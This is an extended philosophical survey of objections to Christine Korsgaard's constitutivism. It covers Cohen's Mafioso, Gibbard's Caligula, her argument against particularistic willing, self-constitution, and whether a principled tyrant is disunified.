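Michael Bratman, an American philosopher who explains agency in terms of plans, also doubted Korsgaard's argument in his 1998 review of the book. On a view like his, the collector's plans for the next auction can organise her choices and rule out conflicting ones. She has to keep those plans consistent, but it isn't obvious that she also has to value her general capacity to make plans. This challenges the step from having particular commitments to valuing humanity, but not the claim that she needs some commitments.

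Even if the regress works, it only gives each person a reason to value her own humanity. Korsgaard does not claim that consistency alone gives that person a reason to value anyone else's. Consistency can require me to admit that your humanity is normative for you, just as mine is for me, but it can't require me to make your reasons my own. She therefore argues separately that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are.

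### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen's best-known counterexample is a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He doesn't think other people's suffering matters in itself, or that he should keep promises simply because he made them. But he holds himself to his code. If he has to do something hideous and feels tempted to back out, he steels himself, because he couldn't live with himself if he failed.

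The Mafioso reflects on his desires and has a stable practical identity, which forbids him certain things. By Korsgaard's account, then, he has obligations, including some to do terrible things. Cohen's example shows that an immoral life is compatible with the claims that reflection demands reasons and that identities supply them, so he does not need to deny either claim. Warmbier (2020), in *Refleksja jako źródło autorytetu*, a Polish article on the authority of reflection, explains that for critics such as Cohen and Nagel, Korsgaard's test of reflection is purely formal, so a Mafia boss can pass it as well as anyone.

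In *Reply*, Korsgaard (1996) answers that the Mafioso's identity would not survive full reflection. If he asked why strength and honour matter, he would find that they matter only because he values his own humanity. Given her other arguments, this would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, so he would have to give up his role.

Korsgaard's reply does not cancel the Mafioso's obligation to his code. In the lectures she had already said that a person who accepts the laws of morality may still be subject to the laws of his narrower identities, and that the more fundamental laws do not always override the others. She gave no account of how to settle conflicts between them. So even a Mafioso who reflected fully might face a real conflict between morality and his code.

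Two later articles defend the appeal to fuller reflection. *Deep Reflection* argues that Cohen overlooks the role of inadequate reflection in immoral action, and that Korsgaard's earlier writing on practical reason can deal with his example. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) argues that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper reflection requires treating others as having equal standing. But if that requirement is part of what counts as proper reflection, the standard the Mafioso fails already includes morality. Someone who doubted that agency leads to morality would want to know why an agent has to reflect in that way.

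Defenders must also explain what the Mafioso is doing before he has reflected properly. According to *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg objected in 1998 that Korsgaard treats actions done for the sake of non-moral identities as not free. It would be odd to call the Mafioso's action unfree just when he resists temptation and acts on his code.

In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea argues that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the resources people use to criticise their own identities, and that without such a justification the laws they give themselves are arbitrary. Suppose, for example, that the Mafioso reflects until his code seems to him beyond question and then stops. Korsgaard thinks he has stopped too soon, but she needs a reason for this that he would have to accept as an agent. The regress to humanity is supposed to supply that reason, so her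 reply to Cohen can be no stronger than the regress.

### Gibbard's Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) imagines a Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, who aims at the suffering of others and is perfectly consistent. His beliefs fit together, he takes effective means to his ends, and further reflection would reveal no conflict in his aims. A defender of Korsgaard can hope that the Mafioso adopted his code from the people around him and would abandon it if he thought harder, but this defence does not work for Caligula.

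Caligula can meet the narrow requirement to act on universal principles. If he counts making other people suffer as a good enough reason to act today, he also counts it as one tomorrow. He can even accept that everyone has the same reason to make others suffer, which means that other people have a reason to make him suffer. This would trouble a tyrant who cared mainly about his own comfort, but a Caligula who was devoted enough to suffering could accept it.

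He can also agree with much of the regress. He may value his own humanity, since he prizes his power to set and pursue ends, and he may admit that his victims value theirs. By Korsgaard's own account, consistency does not then require him to value their humanity himself. Gibbard's example therefore most strongly challenges the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, which her argument that reasons are public has to justify.

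Korsgaard's defenders may object that Gibbard has merely stipulated that Caligula is coherent. If her argument succeeds, nobody could be both cruel and fully coherent, and the fact that we can easily imagine such a man proves little. This objection is fair, but her defenders must still name two of Caligula's attitudes that conflict. The best candidates are the value he places on his own humanity and his contempt for everyone else's. These conflict if he values himself simply as a human being, but not if he values his humanity because it is his.

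In *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, Graves (2020) reaches a related conclusion by comparing Korsgaard with the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Both hold that people must integrate their commitments, which includes giving up incompatible ones. Graves argues that this task cannot by itself account for moral obligation, because a person can resolve a conflict between two commitments by giving up either one. Caligula, for example, could resolve his doubts about cruelty by getting rid of whatever sympathy he had left.

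According to Warmbier, criticism from Cohen and Nagel led Korsgaard to a new version of her argument, which she sketched in the 1996 reply and developed in her later books. Korsgaard opens that reply by asking why a will must act on universal laws at all, a more basic question than whether reflection leads to morality. To answer it, she first considers what would happen to a person who tried to will each act for one occasion only.

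## The argument that a will must act on universal principles

Korsgaard argues that a person who tried to will every act for one occasion only would not be an agent. She published the argument in 1996 and reworked it over the next thirteen years, but it stayed very short, and much of the dispute about it concerns steps she left out.

### Versions of the argument, 1996–2009

The earliest version is in Korsgaard's book *The Sources of Normativity*. In a passage that *Agency and Responsibility* quotes, Korsgaard says that a person is the agent who acts on a desire, not merely the place where it takes effect. It follows, Korsgaard thinks, that someone who endorses acting in a certain way now must endorse acting in the same way on every relevantly similar occasion. If all of a person's decisions were "particular and anomalous", there would be "no identifiable difference" between her acting and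 various impulses moving her body.

The word "identifiable" weakens this version. One toss of a fair coin looks like one toss of a weighted coin, but the coins are different. Similarly, a person might make each of her decisions herself even if nobody could tell them apart from the effects of impulses.

Korsgaard makes a stronger claim in a passage that Smith (2005) quotes in *Willing and Normativity*, a guest post on a philosophy blog. She says that someone with a particularistic will is not one person but "a mere conglomeration" of impulses. On this version, the difference between the person and her impulses disappears rather than just becoming hard to detect, and having a particularistic will is the same as having no will.

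Garnett finds almost identical statements of the argument in the 1999 paper and the 2009 book. Korsgaard based the book on the six Locke Lectures she gave at Oxford in 2002. The blog post *Locke Lectures by Christine Korsgaard* (2007) lists the second lecture as "Practical Reason and the Unity of the Will", which is also the title of the book chapter that contains the argument.

### The premises, and one example

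Garnett sets out the 2009 version in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A being that identifies only with its incentives, and not with any principle of choice, is not an agent. It is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
2. A particularistic willer identifies only with her incentives.
3. Therefore a particularistic willer is not an agent.

Smith illustrates this with a student who wants to study for tomorrow's test but also wants to go to a party tonight. She can't do both, and the conflict between her desires might end in three ways.

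In the first, the stronger desire wins. The student wants to go to the party more, so she goes. On Korsgaard's view she has not chosen anything, because two forces in her conflicted and one prevailed. Smith compares this to extreme addiction, in which one desire controls the addict so completely that it seems wrong to say she is acting.

In the second, the student makes a one-off decision. She decides to study tonight and takes this to have no bearing on any other test or party. If her reason is that the test is tomorrow, she is treating the closeness of a test as a reason to study, and it will be a reason next month as well. Her decision is then not particularistic. To keep it particularistic, she must not see her desire to study as an instance of any general kind. She can then identify only with this particular desire, and nothing distinguishes her from it. An hour later, she may identify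 just as completely with a desire to go to the party. Korsgaard concludes that there is no person here who could have made the choice.

In the third, the student chooses on a principle, such as "I study on the night before a test unless I already know the material". This principle is distinct from both her desires. If she had known the material, the principle would have allowed her to go to the party, even if her desire to study had been stronger. It therefore lets her choose between her desires without simply following the stronger one.

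Someone who has a different maxim for every situation may seem to will particularistically, but doesn't. As Smith points out, situations may differ in important ways, so a maxim might apply only once in a lifetime. It would still be universal if the person were prepared to act on it again whenever all the relevant features recurred.

The other kind of person does whatever she feels inclined to do. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, describes particularistic willing as a principle of always acting on the whim of the moment. But Korsgaard denies that such a person wills particularistically. The person is like the wanton of the 1992 lectures, who treats every inclination as a reason, and this is already a universal principle. Korsgaard's separate complaint is that this principle unifies a person poorly.

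One student's strongest desire simply moves her. Another student makes it her principle to follow her strongest desire, and she counts as an agent because she regards the strength of a desire as a reason. The two might spend every evening of their lives in the same way, and an observer might never learn which was which. A person can therefore meet the requirement to act on universal principles and still live a life that looks, from outside, like a mere sequence of impulses.

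### Provisionally universal principles

The student's principle will have exceptions. The party might be a farewell for a close friend moving abroad in the morning, and the student might rightly decide to go. If universal principles could have no exceptions, hardly anyone would act on them, and Korsgaard's argument would imply that there are hardly any agents.

She deals with this by distinguishing principles that are merely general from principles that are *provisionally universal*. *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests* quotes her account of the difference from the 2002 lectures. We expect exceptions to a merely general principle, and "nothing happens" when we meet one, but we have to revise a provisionally universal principle when we meet an exception. The student would have to change her principle to something like "I study on the night before a test unless I already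 know the material or a close friend is leaving". She may need to change it again later, because she can't foresee every complication, but she is committed to there being some explanation of why this case is different.

Schlosser objects in *Review of Self-Constitution* that Korsgaard has no clear argument for requiring this much. Even if nobody can will particularistically, a person might have merely general principles. The student might usually study before tests but sometimes not, without thinking the exceptions need explaining.

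Korsgaard could reply by asking what happens on the nights when this student doesn't study. The student's general principle allows for exceptions without specifying them, so it doesn't settle what to do on those nights. Either something else she accepts makes the night an exception, in which case her principle is more complete than she realised, or an impulse decided. But this reply applies only to the exceptional nights. On all the others the student acts on her principle, so she is not a mere heap of impulses. It seems that an agent could act on principle most of the time and leave a few decisions to impulse.

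Kant gave a similar argument in his unpublished notes. As *Generating General Duties* explains, he thought that if laws are merely general, people will make exceptions haphazardly, so the exceptions should be part of the law. The paper denies, however, that the duties in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* are provisionally universal. Kant derives them from premises, so if a duty proves mistaken, it makes no sense to patch the conclusion instead of correcting the premises and deriving a new duty. After stating the duties, he also asks about difficult cases, such as whether someone infected with rabies may commit suicide, but he doesn't revise the duties in response.

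This is a point about how to read Kant, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't depend on it. On the paper's own account, Kant can leave his duties merely general because people test exceptions to them with the categorical imperative, which itself has no exceptions. So on this view a rule of thumb is safe only if an exceptionless principle determines when to depart from it, much as Korsgaard would expect.

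### The paradox of self-constitution

If a person becomes an agent by choosing on principle, it is unclear who makes the choice. Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution and asks, "how can you constitute yourself, create yourself, unless you are already there?" According to Schlosser, she answers that the choice itself constitutes the self, and that no self exists beforehand to make it.

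Her model for this is a living thing. Following Aristotle, she says that the function of a giraffe is to go on being a giraffe and to produce other giraffes. A giraffe eats leaves, its body turns the leaves into muscle and bone, and these let it reach more leaves. It is always making itself, and we don't suppose that a finished giraffe must already exist to do the making.

Chappell therefore reads self-constitution as self-maintenance as much as self-creation. This explains how there can be more than one self-constituting action. If a single action created the self, later actions would have nothing left to create. If it took a series of actions, nobody could judge how well any of them had constituted the agent until the series was complete. But an animal that eats today has fed itself, even though it must eat again tomorrow. Similarly, the student who chooses on principle tonight maintains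 herself as an agent, even though she will have to do so again.

The capacity to act on principles may develop gradually, as Chappell suggests by comparing it with learning to read. A child who can't read in June may be able to by the end of July, but there need be no exact day on which she first could. This offers a possible reply to the worry that an agent must, it seems, have acted on a principle for a first time, and that it is hard to see how she managed it.

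Schlosser thinks that the real paradox concerns responsibility. Korsgaard holds that people are truly responsible only if they create themselves. If the self comes into existence through a choice, how can it be responsible for that choice? The comparison with a giraffe helps a little. An adult's earlier choices have already shaped her character, and she can answer for what she does with it. But she made her earliest choices as a child who was barely an agent and had no say in her temperament. The account can explain how responsibility grows, but it is much less clear that it can explain the complete self-creation Korsgaard seems to require.

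The comparison with a giraffe also does not support the need for universal principles. A giraffe maintains itself without choosing anything. Its example shows that something can maintain itself without an earlier maker, but Korsgaard still needs the argument against particularistic willing to show that agents maintain themselves *by acting on universal principles*.

### Identifying with a desire

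Garnett first objects to the premise that an agent must identify with a principle of choice. Korsgaard argues that otherwise the principle would be one more force in the agent, and she would be a spectator when it prevailed over the others. Garnett replies that people can identify with desires too. The student who wants to study might also have a higher-order desire that her desire to study be the one that moves her. If she identifies with this higher-order desire, she experiences it as an expression of herself and is no more a spectator than someone who identifies with a principle.

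Korsgaard might answer that a higher-order desire is still a desire, and so a force acting on the student. Garnett thinks this merely restates Korsgaard's picture of the mind, in which incentives begin "out there" and principles are always "in here". Korsgaard needs to give a reason why nobody can identify with an incentive.

Pendlebury discusses other critics, including Kyla Ebels-Duggan, Matthew Boyle and Richard Moran, who have since objected to this picture's treatment of desires as alien impulses. If desires belong to a person's rational mind from the start, Garnett's objection becomes stronger in one way, because a higher-order desire no longer looks like an outside force. But this view may also help Korsgaard, because such a desire presents something as worth doing for some feature it has. If studying appeals to the student because the test is tomorrow, her desire already contains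 a consideration that applies to other tests, so she doesn't have to look beyond her desires to find something general.

### The regress of principles

Perhaps the student who identifies with a higher-order desire has stopped reflecting too soon. If she went on, she would notice this desire too and have to ask whether to endorse it. Garnett's second objection is that the same is true of principles. The student can step back from "I study the night before a test" and see it as a habit her parents drilled into her. To decide whether to keep it, she would need a higher principle, and she could step back from that too.

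Korsgaard raises this difficulty herself in the introduction to *The Constitution of Agency*, her 2008 collection of essays. If a person always needs a reason to follow one principle and not another, there must be a further principle behind every principle. She answers that the regress ends with principles that are constitutive of the rational activity the person is already engaged in.

A story by Lewis Carroll gives some support to this answer. A tortoise accepts P, and accepts that if P then Q, but refuses to conclude Q. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that Q follows from the first two, but it still doesn't draw the conclusion, and no number of added premises will make it do so. *Constructivism and particularism* takes this to show that recognising a form of inference as valid is different from reasoning with it, and credits Korsgaard with developing the point in other ways.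 In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard says that rational requirements govern the activity of thinking. To follow such a requirement is to take it as an instruction, and a thinker doesn't need a second instruction to follow it.

Garnett allows that this may be right, but denies that Korsgaard can use it here. She is trying to prove that conforming to principles is constitutive of action, so she can't assume it to defend one of her premises. He also thinks people avoid endless reflection in a much more ordinary way. At some point circumstances force them to act, so they stop reflecting and act on something they identify with and have not yet stepped back from, which could be a desire just as easily as a principle.

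Korsgaard's answer has more in its favor than this suggests, because inference is general by its nature. If someone inferred Q today but tomorrow refused to draw a conclusion from premises of exactly the same form, without claiming that the cases differed, we would doubt that she had really been reasoning when she inferred Q. If deciding what to do is a kind of reasoning, we should expect practical decisions to be general too. Korsgaard's opponent must then say that some actions, including some that follow a good deal of reflection, don't come from reasoning at all.

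### The mother who cannot give up her child

Garnett's third objection uses a case of this kind from Frankfurt, who imagines a mother deciding whether to give up her child for adoption. She concludes that the reasons favour doing so. But when the time comes to sign the papers, she finds that she can't, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She acts on an inclination, and on reflection she supports it only with a further inclination to act on it. Frankfurt thinks her decision deeply expresses her character. Garnett asks why we should deny that she is an agent.

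Korsgaard tries to answer a similar objection in a footnote. She asks why a particularistic willer can't keep herself distinct from her incentives by saying of each one, "I am the one who acts on *that* incentive". This willer can't regard the incentive as belonging to any type, so she can't name it and can only point to it in her mind. Korsgaard thinks this "mental pointing" is empty, because by "that incentive" the willer can only mean the one she is acting on now. She is therefore thinking only that she is acting on the incentive she is acting on.

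Garnett replies that the mother does not need to point, because she knows what type of desire she has, namely a desire to keep a child. She wants this desire to move her now, but she need not want other mothers to act on such desires, or want to act on a similar one herself in a decision about another child. Similarly, her child may know that his blanket is a blanket and still want that one rather than another exactly like it. A person can therefore think in general terms and still will something particular.

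A commenter on Smith's post raised a similar worry about much more ordinary actions. At a party he sees an interesting dessert, wants it and eats it. He doesn't think about future desserts, either to include them in his decision or to exclude them. When he corrects a misspelling in a paper, he is concerned only with that misspelling. Chappell makes the related point that in real life people rarely decide to be frivolous and usually just fall into it.

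These everyday cases are easier for Korsgaard to accommodate. Someone can act on a principle without thinking of it at the time. If we asked the man why he ate the dessert, he would probably say that it looked delicious, which would count in favour of other desserts too. He admits that he has a general aversion to misspellings. The mother is a harder case because she has reflected and acts against the only general conclusion she has reached.

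Korsgaard could say that the mother's desire overpowered her, as an addict's does, and the words "cannot bring herself" do suggest this. But unlike an addict, who may wish to be rid of his craving, the mother endorses her desire and would be horrified to lose it. Korsgaard could instead attribute to her an unspoken principle of never giving up a child of hers, whatever the reasons for doing so. Many mothers no doubt have such a principle, but Garnett argues that this one might not. If Korsgaard insisted that the mother must have one, she would be assuming what she set out to prove.

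A more modest reply would be that keeping a child takes years. Suppose the adoption agency comes back the next morning with the same papers. If the mother's refusal the day before has no bearing on what she does now, it is doubtful that she ever decided to keep the child. At most she put off signing. To have made this decision, she must treat it as still counting the next day, when nothing important has changed. But this only commits her to being consistent about the same child over time. That falls well short of a universal law, since it doesn't commit her to doing the same for any other child, let alone to a view about what other mothers should do.

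### Whether strong desires leave the agent out

Schlosser mainly criticizes the idea that someone whose strongest desire settles what she does is only a passive spectator. Many philosophers, often called Humeans, hold that an action is a movement that a person's desires and beliefs cause in the right way. They would say that when the student's desire for the party moves her to go, she herself is acting, since the desire is part of her. Another commenter on Smith's post responds similarly to Korsgaard's claim that a conglomeration of impulses is not a person, asking why a person couldn't be such a conglomeration, perhaps with other things included.

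Schlosser argues that Korsgaard begs the question against this view. He compares her position with a debate about free will. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that agents cause their actions in a way that we can't explain in terms of events. He recognised that both sides believe that agents cause their actions, and that they disagree only over whether this consists of some events causing others. Simply declaring that the agent doesn't cause an action when her desires do can't settle that disagreement. Schlosser adds that Humeans can regard a person as an organised system rather than a mere bundle of mental states. They may also be able to explain how an action expresses the whole person, for example by appealing to whether she performs it wholeheartedly.

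Korsgaard's best defence is that she is describing how things look to someone making a decision. The student can't decide between studying and the party by waiting to see which desire turns out to be stronger. This is persuasive as a claim about how the student must *regard* her choice, but Korsgaard's conclusion that no agent exists without a principle is about what the student is. To reach it, Korsgaard has to rely on her view that agency belongs to the practical standpoint, from which people choose, and not to the standpoint from which they explain behaviour. A Humean who thinks that agency can be fully understood by explaining behaviour will not accept this view.

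Other philosophers accept that agents act on reasons but deny that reasons come from an agent's own principles. Korsgaard calls one such view *substantive realism* and attributes it to Thomas Scanlon, Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz. It holds that reasons are facts that count in favour of doing something, and that people discover them. On this view, the student needs only to notice that the test is tomorrow and respond accordingly. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard objects that such reasons might never settle what to do, because there could be some considerations for studying, some against, and nothing more to say. She also finds it suspiciously lucky that people who need reasons to decide happen to find them. But she concedes that it may be unfair to press the first objection too hard, since every theory has trouble giving definite answers in some cases.

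Realists can defend much the same requirement with a different argument. Scanlon thinks that anyone who takes something to be a reason is committed to its counting as one in relevantly similar cases. If he is right, the student must treat like cases alike because of what it is to judge that something is a reason, and this doesn't depend on the unity of her will. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy disagrees, holding that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, and that people can have reasons without principles behind them. The narrow requirement might still hold on Scanlon's grounds if Korsgaard's argument for it failed, but it would then show nothing about what makes someone an agent.

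### A limit on form only

Suppose all these objections fail, and every agent must act on principles she is prepared to apply in all relevantly similar cases. As Garnett observes, at this stage of the argument any law an agent chooses for herself meets that requirement. The student could live by the principle of always studying before a test, or of never missing a party.

Chappell discusses the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family and goes to Tahiti to paint. Gauguin might act on the principle that anyone with a great artistic gift should go wherever he can make the best use of it. He can apply this to every gifted father, and even accept that his own father would have been right to leave him to pursue a similar gift. We may think he treats his family very badly, but he consistently acts on a universal principle.

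If the argument succeeds, it rules out a way of pursuing ends, but no particular end. A person would not be acting as an agent if she pursued an end on a single occasion, for no reason that could ever apply again. But she could pursue the same end on a principle. To rule out any end, Korsgaard has to show that some principles unify an agent better than others, or that an agent's principles must be laws for all rational beings and not only for herself.

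## Bad action and degrees of unity

Korsgaard also needs the claim that some principles unify an agent better than other principles do, to explain how people can do wrong. If the categorical imperative is constitutive of action, behaviour that violates it seems not to be action at all. A man who swindles his neighbour would not have acted, just as someone who sneezes has not, and it would be hard to see how anyone could blame him.

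Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, traces the problem of bad action to Kant, who treats an autonomous will and a morally good will as the same thing. She asks whether a person who treats others badly can still be an agent, and whether he can do so autonomously, meaning that he deliberately chooses to act badly.

The answer depends partly on what an agent is, and *Agency and Responsibility* complains that Korsgaard gives no single definition. Sometimes she means only a person insofar as she is active, and sometimes the originator of her own actions. The swindler is plainly an agent in the first sense, but Korsgaard's argument about unity depends on the second, stricter sense, because it starts from what makes a movement the person's own.

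### Actions that are defective by degrees

Korsgaard answers that actions, like houses, can meet their constitutive standards to different degrees. Good actions constitute the person well, making her the unified author of what she does, and bad ones partly fail to do this. On this view, the swindle is defective but still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house.

This works only if people can conform to the principles of practical reason to different degrees. Garnett doubts that the categorical imperative, in Korsgaard's narrow sense, allows for degrees. Either a person identifies with some principle of choice, or she is a particularistic willer and so, on Korsgaard's account, not an agent. Counting how many of a person's decisions she makes on principle would not solve the problem, because a swindler who cheats on principle every time would count as conforming completely.

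Korsgaard therefore looks at the quality of the principle as well. According to Pauer-Studer, Korsgaard thinks an autonomous will can go wrong in two ways. A person can let somebody else's will govern her own, as Harriet Smith does when she lets Emma Woodhouse decide whom she should marry. Or she can give herself a principle that has the form of a law but is the wrong law. Korsgaard develops this second idea in a chapter of *Self-Constitution* on defective action, using characters from Plato.

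### Plato's badly governed souls

In the later books of the *Republic*, Socrates describes four kinds of city that fall short of the ideal one, each worse than the last, and a person who resembles each. Korsgaard treats each of these people as having a different principle of choice.

The *timocratic* person does what is honourable. He may behave very well as long as honour and justice require the same thing, but he will have difficulty doing right if it would disgrace him.

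The *oligarchic* person does what is prudent. Plato's example is a man who cares about money and suppresses his other desires because he might lose his property by indulging them. He has a reputation for honesty, but if he became an orphan's guardian and could safely steal from the child, he would. Plato says this man is in a way two people, since his better desires mostly control his worse ones without having persuaded them.

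The *democratic* person does whatever he wants at the time. In Plato's description, he drinks to flute music one day and diets on water the next, then takes up exercise, idleness, politics or what he thinks is philosophy.

The *tyrannical* person serves a single obsession. Plato ranks him last, and Korsgaard follows him.

She contrasts all four with the *aristocratic* person, whose principle is to do what is just. On her account, the others hold together in many circumstances but "fall apart" in some. The just person never falls apart, because her principles are universal and she can go on acting on them whatever her circumstances.

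The oligarch suggests what it might mean for an agent to lose unity. Fear keeps his desires in order, and they get out of control when he has nothing to fear. We can see that he is divided without first deciding that theft is unjust. Korsgaard needs something similar to be true of the other characters, and she discusses the democratic person in most detail.

### Jeremy's evening

Jeremy, a college student, sits down at his desk to study for an exam. He is too restless to concentrate, so he decides to take a walk first. The walk takes him past a bookshop, where he sees an enticing title and goes in to look at the book. Before he finds it, he meets his friend Neil, who invites him to join some other students for a beer at the bar next door. Jeremy decides to have just one. While he waits for it, the noise gives him a headache, and he goes home without drinking anything. By now he is in too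 much pain to study. He has hardly had a walk, and he hasn't looked at the book, drunk the beer or prepared for the exam.

In a passage Garnett quotes, Korsgaard says that each impulse leads Jeremy to an action that "completely undercuts the satisfaction of the last one". So although he keeps acting, he is "almost completely incapable of effective action".

Garnett asks which requirement Jeremy has broken. Jeremy wants to do well in the examination and doesn't study, but he hasn't broken the hypothetical imperative, because it allows people to give up their ends. His principle is to act on his strongest desire, so when he wants fresh air more than he wants to study, he takes this as a conclusive reason to give up studying as his end. By the time he is in the bookshop, he no longer has an end that being there frustrates.

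He also stands by his maxims. On Garnett's reading, his maxim is to study in order to satisfy his strongest current desire, which happens to be a desire to do well in his exam. He can keep to this maxim all evening, whatever he ends up doing. If his maxim were instead "I will study this evening in order to do well in my exam", he would have abandoned it within the hour.

Commitment to particular ends can't be what makes people unified if Korsgaard's ranking is right. A lack of it seems to explain what is wrong with Jeremy, who has no lasting commitment to any particular end, such as passing the examination. It would also mean that his principle unifies him badly even though he follows it faithfully. But the tyrant is more committed to a particular end than anyone else, and might pursue power for forty years without letting a headache or a friend distract him. Korsgaard ranks him last, although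 on this explanation he should come first.

### Why the tyrant comes last

Plato argues for his ranking by comparing a tyrannical soul to a city under a tyrant, where the worst part has enslaved the rest. He concludes that the soul as a whole, like the city, does not do what it wants. This holds even if one desire is fully satisfied, because the person is not the same as that desire.

This fits Korsgaard's Constitutional Model, on which appetite proposes an action and reason decides whether to do it. The tyrant's reason seems to have lost this role and only looks for ways to satisfy his obsession. Korsgaard, in *Constitutivism and the virtues*, describes an agent as "autonomously efficacious", which suggests how she could criticise both Jeremy and the tyrant. Jeremy isn't effective, and the tyrant, though effective, isn't autonomous because his obsession governs him.

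The just person also holds her commitments differently from the tyrant. She treats her maxims as provisional and reconsiders them when something relevant changes. In Garnett's example, a just person makes a promise and then discovers that she has to break it to save the whole world. She does not simply keep it out of stubbornness. The tyrant, as Korsgaard describes him, pursues his end whatever happens.

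Garnett replies that the just person is equally stubborn about her highest principle. She will revise any particular commitment, but not the principle of doing what is just. Jeremy likewise keeps his principle of doing what he most wants while changing his plans all evening. So it is unclear why a willingness to revise particular commitments makes the just person more unified than Jeremy, or why a fixed highest principle makes the tyrant less unified than she is.

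### Two meanings of unity

Garnett thinks Korsgaard has changed the subject. She first used the comparison with a city to explain how a group can act at all, and any constitution is enough for that. A person has this kind of unity, *procedural unity*, as soon as she has some principle of choice.

In discussing bad action, Korsgaard asks how *good* a constitution is. She argues that constitutions exist to unify the soul, so defective ones must leave it disunified and to that extent undermine agency. Garnett points out that this requires a richer notion of unity. Jeremy and the tyrant each have a principle of choice, and so have procedural unity. Any unity they lack must be *substantive unity*, which comes from having a principle that holds a person together well. The argument against particularistic willing showed at most that agents need procedural unity, so Korsgaard needs a new argument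 that they also need substantive unity.

She might answer that anything made of parts needs unity to be what it is. A pile of bricks and cement is not a house, and a heap of incentives is not an agent. Garnett accepts that there may be some truth in this, but a thing can be unified in one way and not in another. A terrorist organisation can agree completely on its ideology while its members live in different countries and have no common chain of command. He adds two arguments that are clearly fallacious:

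- Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts would seem not to belong together. Houses need unity, so Gehry lives in a defective house.
- Republican constitutions separate the powers of government. Constitutions need unity, so republican constitutions are defective.

Gehry's house can give perfectly good shelter, and the unity a house needs for that doesn't depend on whether its parts match. The example of separated powers is less clearly a problem for Korsgaard. She thinks a city acts as one because its parts have different roles and accept each other's decisions, and the branches of a republic with separated powers can do this. But if this is the unity that constitutions need, it is procedural unity again, and a republic can have it while pursuing very unjust policies.

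Substantive unity might therefore be an *external* standard. Some agents are more unified than others, just as some are more imaginative or more agile, and we may have good reasons to want to be more unified. But clumsiness doesn't make someone less of an agent, and Korsgaard has to explain why disunity would.

One could also defend Korsgaard by saying that procedural unity itself comes in degrees. A government whose orders reach only the suburbs of the capital has a constitution that is partly in force, and a weak-willed person may follow her own principle only half the time. Garnett may be too quick to doubt that such unity comes in degrees on the grounds that a group seems either to have a shared constitution or not. A scale of unity lets Korsgaard say that weakness of will damages agency. But it measures how faithfully people follow their principles, whatever those are, so Jeremy would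 score well on it and a disciplined tyrant would score very well.

### The just person who has Jeremy's evening

Korsgaard could insist that Jeremy's evening shows what is wrong with his principle. Garnett answers that a just person could have the same evening. Suppose the book in the shop is a rare edition that Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and he is in love with Neil. His lasting projects are now to do well in the examination, make his father happy and win Neil's affection. He goes for a walk to clear his head so that he will study better. When he sees the book, he decides on reflection that the chance to buy it is worth a delay. When Neil invites him for a drink, he decides to risk losing the book and give up studying that night rather than rebuff Neil. Then his headache starts, and he has to go home.

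This Jeremy gets no more done than the original one, although he has chosen carefully each time. Korsgaard's account of the just person allows for such an evening, and Korsgaard accepts that the just person may fail to do what is just. So a person whose actions undercut each other on some occasion is not necessarily disunified.

The two Jeremys still differ. The just one has had bad luck and will probably pass his examination next week. The original Jeremy can expect many more evenings like this, because any new desire can make him drop what he is doing. Korsgaard could therefore say that a constitution unifies a person if it lets her carry out her plans reliably in a wide range of circumstances. This seems to be the best account of what is wrong with Jeremy, and it doesn't rely on any moral assumption. But it also counts in favour of the tyrant, who carries out his plans more reliably than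 most people.

Garnett also questions whether the other characters lose their unity at all. The timocratic person can try to do what is honourable in any situation, the oligarch what is prudent, and Jeremy what he most wants. Circumstances may prevent them from succeeding, as they may for the just person, but they can still tell from their principles what to aim at.

### Whether an efficient tyrant is disunified

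A man whose only final end is to rule his country might plan patiently, drop methods that don't work, keep his temper and sleep well. Someone who thinks he is disunified could point to four defects, but none clearly applies to him.

He might be ineffective, as Jeremy is. But by hypothesis he isn't.

A tyrant might be in conflict with himself. Plato's tyrannical man is full of fear and regret because his obsession has suppressed desires he still has. Many real tyrants may be like this, and we can call them divided without assuming anything about justice. But whether a particular tyrant is like this depends on his psychology. Someone who never had much sympathy for others, or who got rid of it long ago, has no such desires to suppress.

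The tyrant might be unable to step back from his obsession and ask whether to serve it. He would then resemble an addict, and on Korsgaard's view the obsession would be acting in him. This too is a defect we can describe without mentioning justice. But our tyrant may have asked himself whether power is worth devoting his life to and decided that it is. If he would reconsider after learning something new about what power is like, he is as reflective about his end as the stamp collector is about hers.

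Finally, his principle, "do whatever gives me the most power", covers almost every situation. Where it leaves a tie, he can toss a coin, and principles of justice leave ties too. A utilitarian, who always tries to produce the greatest total happiness, also has a principle that applies everywhere. Covering every case does not show that a principle is just.

Korsgaard can still call the tyrant disunified if the parts of a soul have claims on each other that he ignores. Reason would be entitled to decide which ends are good, and his other desires would be entitled to be considered. But Plato calls this arrangement justice, so it can't be an independent reason for thinking that unity requires justice. It would also be justice only among the parts of the tyrant's own soul, and he could consider all his desires fairly before deciding to imprison his opponents.

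An efficient and reflective tyrant, then, seems disunified in any of these senses only if we first assume some form of justice. He might still be in conflict with his future self or with other people in a way that matters to his agency, but Korsgaard needs arguments beyond the comparison with Plato's cities to show that.

### Evil agents

The tyrant acts on a principle, a difficulty Raymond Critch points to in the title of his 2013 article, *Principled Tyranny: Can Korsgaard Explain Evil Action?* Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard can't adequately explain evil actions or evil people. He regards this as a failure on the theory's own terms, since she offers a comprehensive theory of action. He concludes that if self-constitution is the key to agency, we have to abandon the elements she takes from Plato and Kant.

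This would let the tyrant constitute himself as well as anyone else. The theory would also lose most of its interest for moral philosophers, because self-constitution would no longer give people a reason to prefer justice to tyranny. It would still require them to choose on principle and pursue their ends effectively.

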